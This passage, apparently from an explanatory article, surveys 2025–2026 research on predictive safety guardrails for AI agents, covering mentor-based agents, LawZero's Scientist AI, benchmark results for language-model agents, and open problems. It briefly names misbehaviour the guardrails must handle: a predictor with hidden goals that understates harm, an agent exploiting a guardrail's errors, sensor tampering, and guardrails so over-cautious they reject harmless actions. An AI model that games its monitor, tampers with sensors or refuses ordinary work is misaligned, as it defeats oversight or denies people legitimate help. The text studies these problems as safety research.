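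Unlike the 2020 paper, Ebtekar and Cohen's shows how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. The number of steps on which it is clearly worse grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps so far. They also prove that the agent never causes a new event before a mentor does if L is large enough for the length of the event's description. Each extra bit of description doubles both the required L and their upper bound on how often the agent must call a mentor for safety. No computer can run the agent exactly, and they have not yet tested an approximation.

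### Guardrails of 2025 and 2026

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, plans to build a guardrail of this general kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts the consequences of another system's actions without goals of its own. It would reject an action if the estimated probability of harm crossed a threshold. It could also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because probabilities conditional on such a premise are unreliable.

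*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal more precise. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. For example, an increase in risk from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the log-odds by about 2.3.

The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which averages over models, so it is closer to the weighted average in the bandit experiment than to the worst plausible model, although the design allows for a safety margin. The main theorem addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals and a systematic tendency to understate harm. It does not cover errors caused only by a lack of data, such as the robot's in its first autumn. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November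 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail for language-model agents that carry out tasks on computers or in simulated homes. The guardrail has a language model predict the consequences of each action and sends risky actions back for revision. It relies on a single forecast rather than a set of weighted models. The table shows the results without and with the guardrail.

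| Agent | Office tasks: safety score | Office tasks: completion score | Household tasks: confirmed safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four agents safer on office tasks, but only one agent safely completed more household tasks. It used about six times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, on office tasks and three times as many on household tasks. The forecasts also missed many risky cases and became less reliable further ahead. Some of the safety gains persisted even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come just from making the agent reconsider.

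### Over-caution, computation and the meaning of harm

A guardrail can reject almost everything, as the exploding bandit showed. In a richer environment, some simple model will nearly always fit the data and still predict disaster from a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems and suggest using a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter do. If the mentor takes the action and nothing bad happens, the model that predicted disaster loses weight. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent ask only in states far from any relevant state it has asked about before. Relying on a mentor works only if the mentor is available and knows a safe action. It also helps little with tasks that no mentor can perform, which Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge their agent may never attempt.

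Better models can reduce over-caution too. *SafePred* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents that operate computers, found that weaker language models often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk. But *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program that behaves dangerously while allowing all the others. The proof covers arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out a perfect guardrail for a small, finite task.

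Computation is a more immediate obstacle. Outside small examples, nobody can calculate the exact weights of all the models, and finding the worst plausible one is harder still. The usual workaround is to train a neural network to approximate the answer, but then the guarantee no longer applies directly, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposes adding safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. Its accuracy results hold only in the limit of infinite data and computation, so they cannot be used to determine how large the margin must be.

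People also have to decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues need a process that produces data about harm, though not a formal definition of it, and they leave building that process to future work. If people write the rule in ordinary language, the agent can weight several interpretations of it and reject an action that is too harmful under even one plausible interpretation. A vague rule therefore makes the agent more cautious.

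The same method can help with faulty labels. In one model, H may record actual harm, and in another, whatever the sensor reports. While the sensor works, both models fit the data equally well, so with a small enough α the guardrail keeps both. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the first model, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once the sensor has failed, however, the second model fits the data better.
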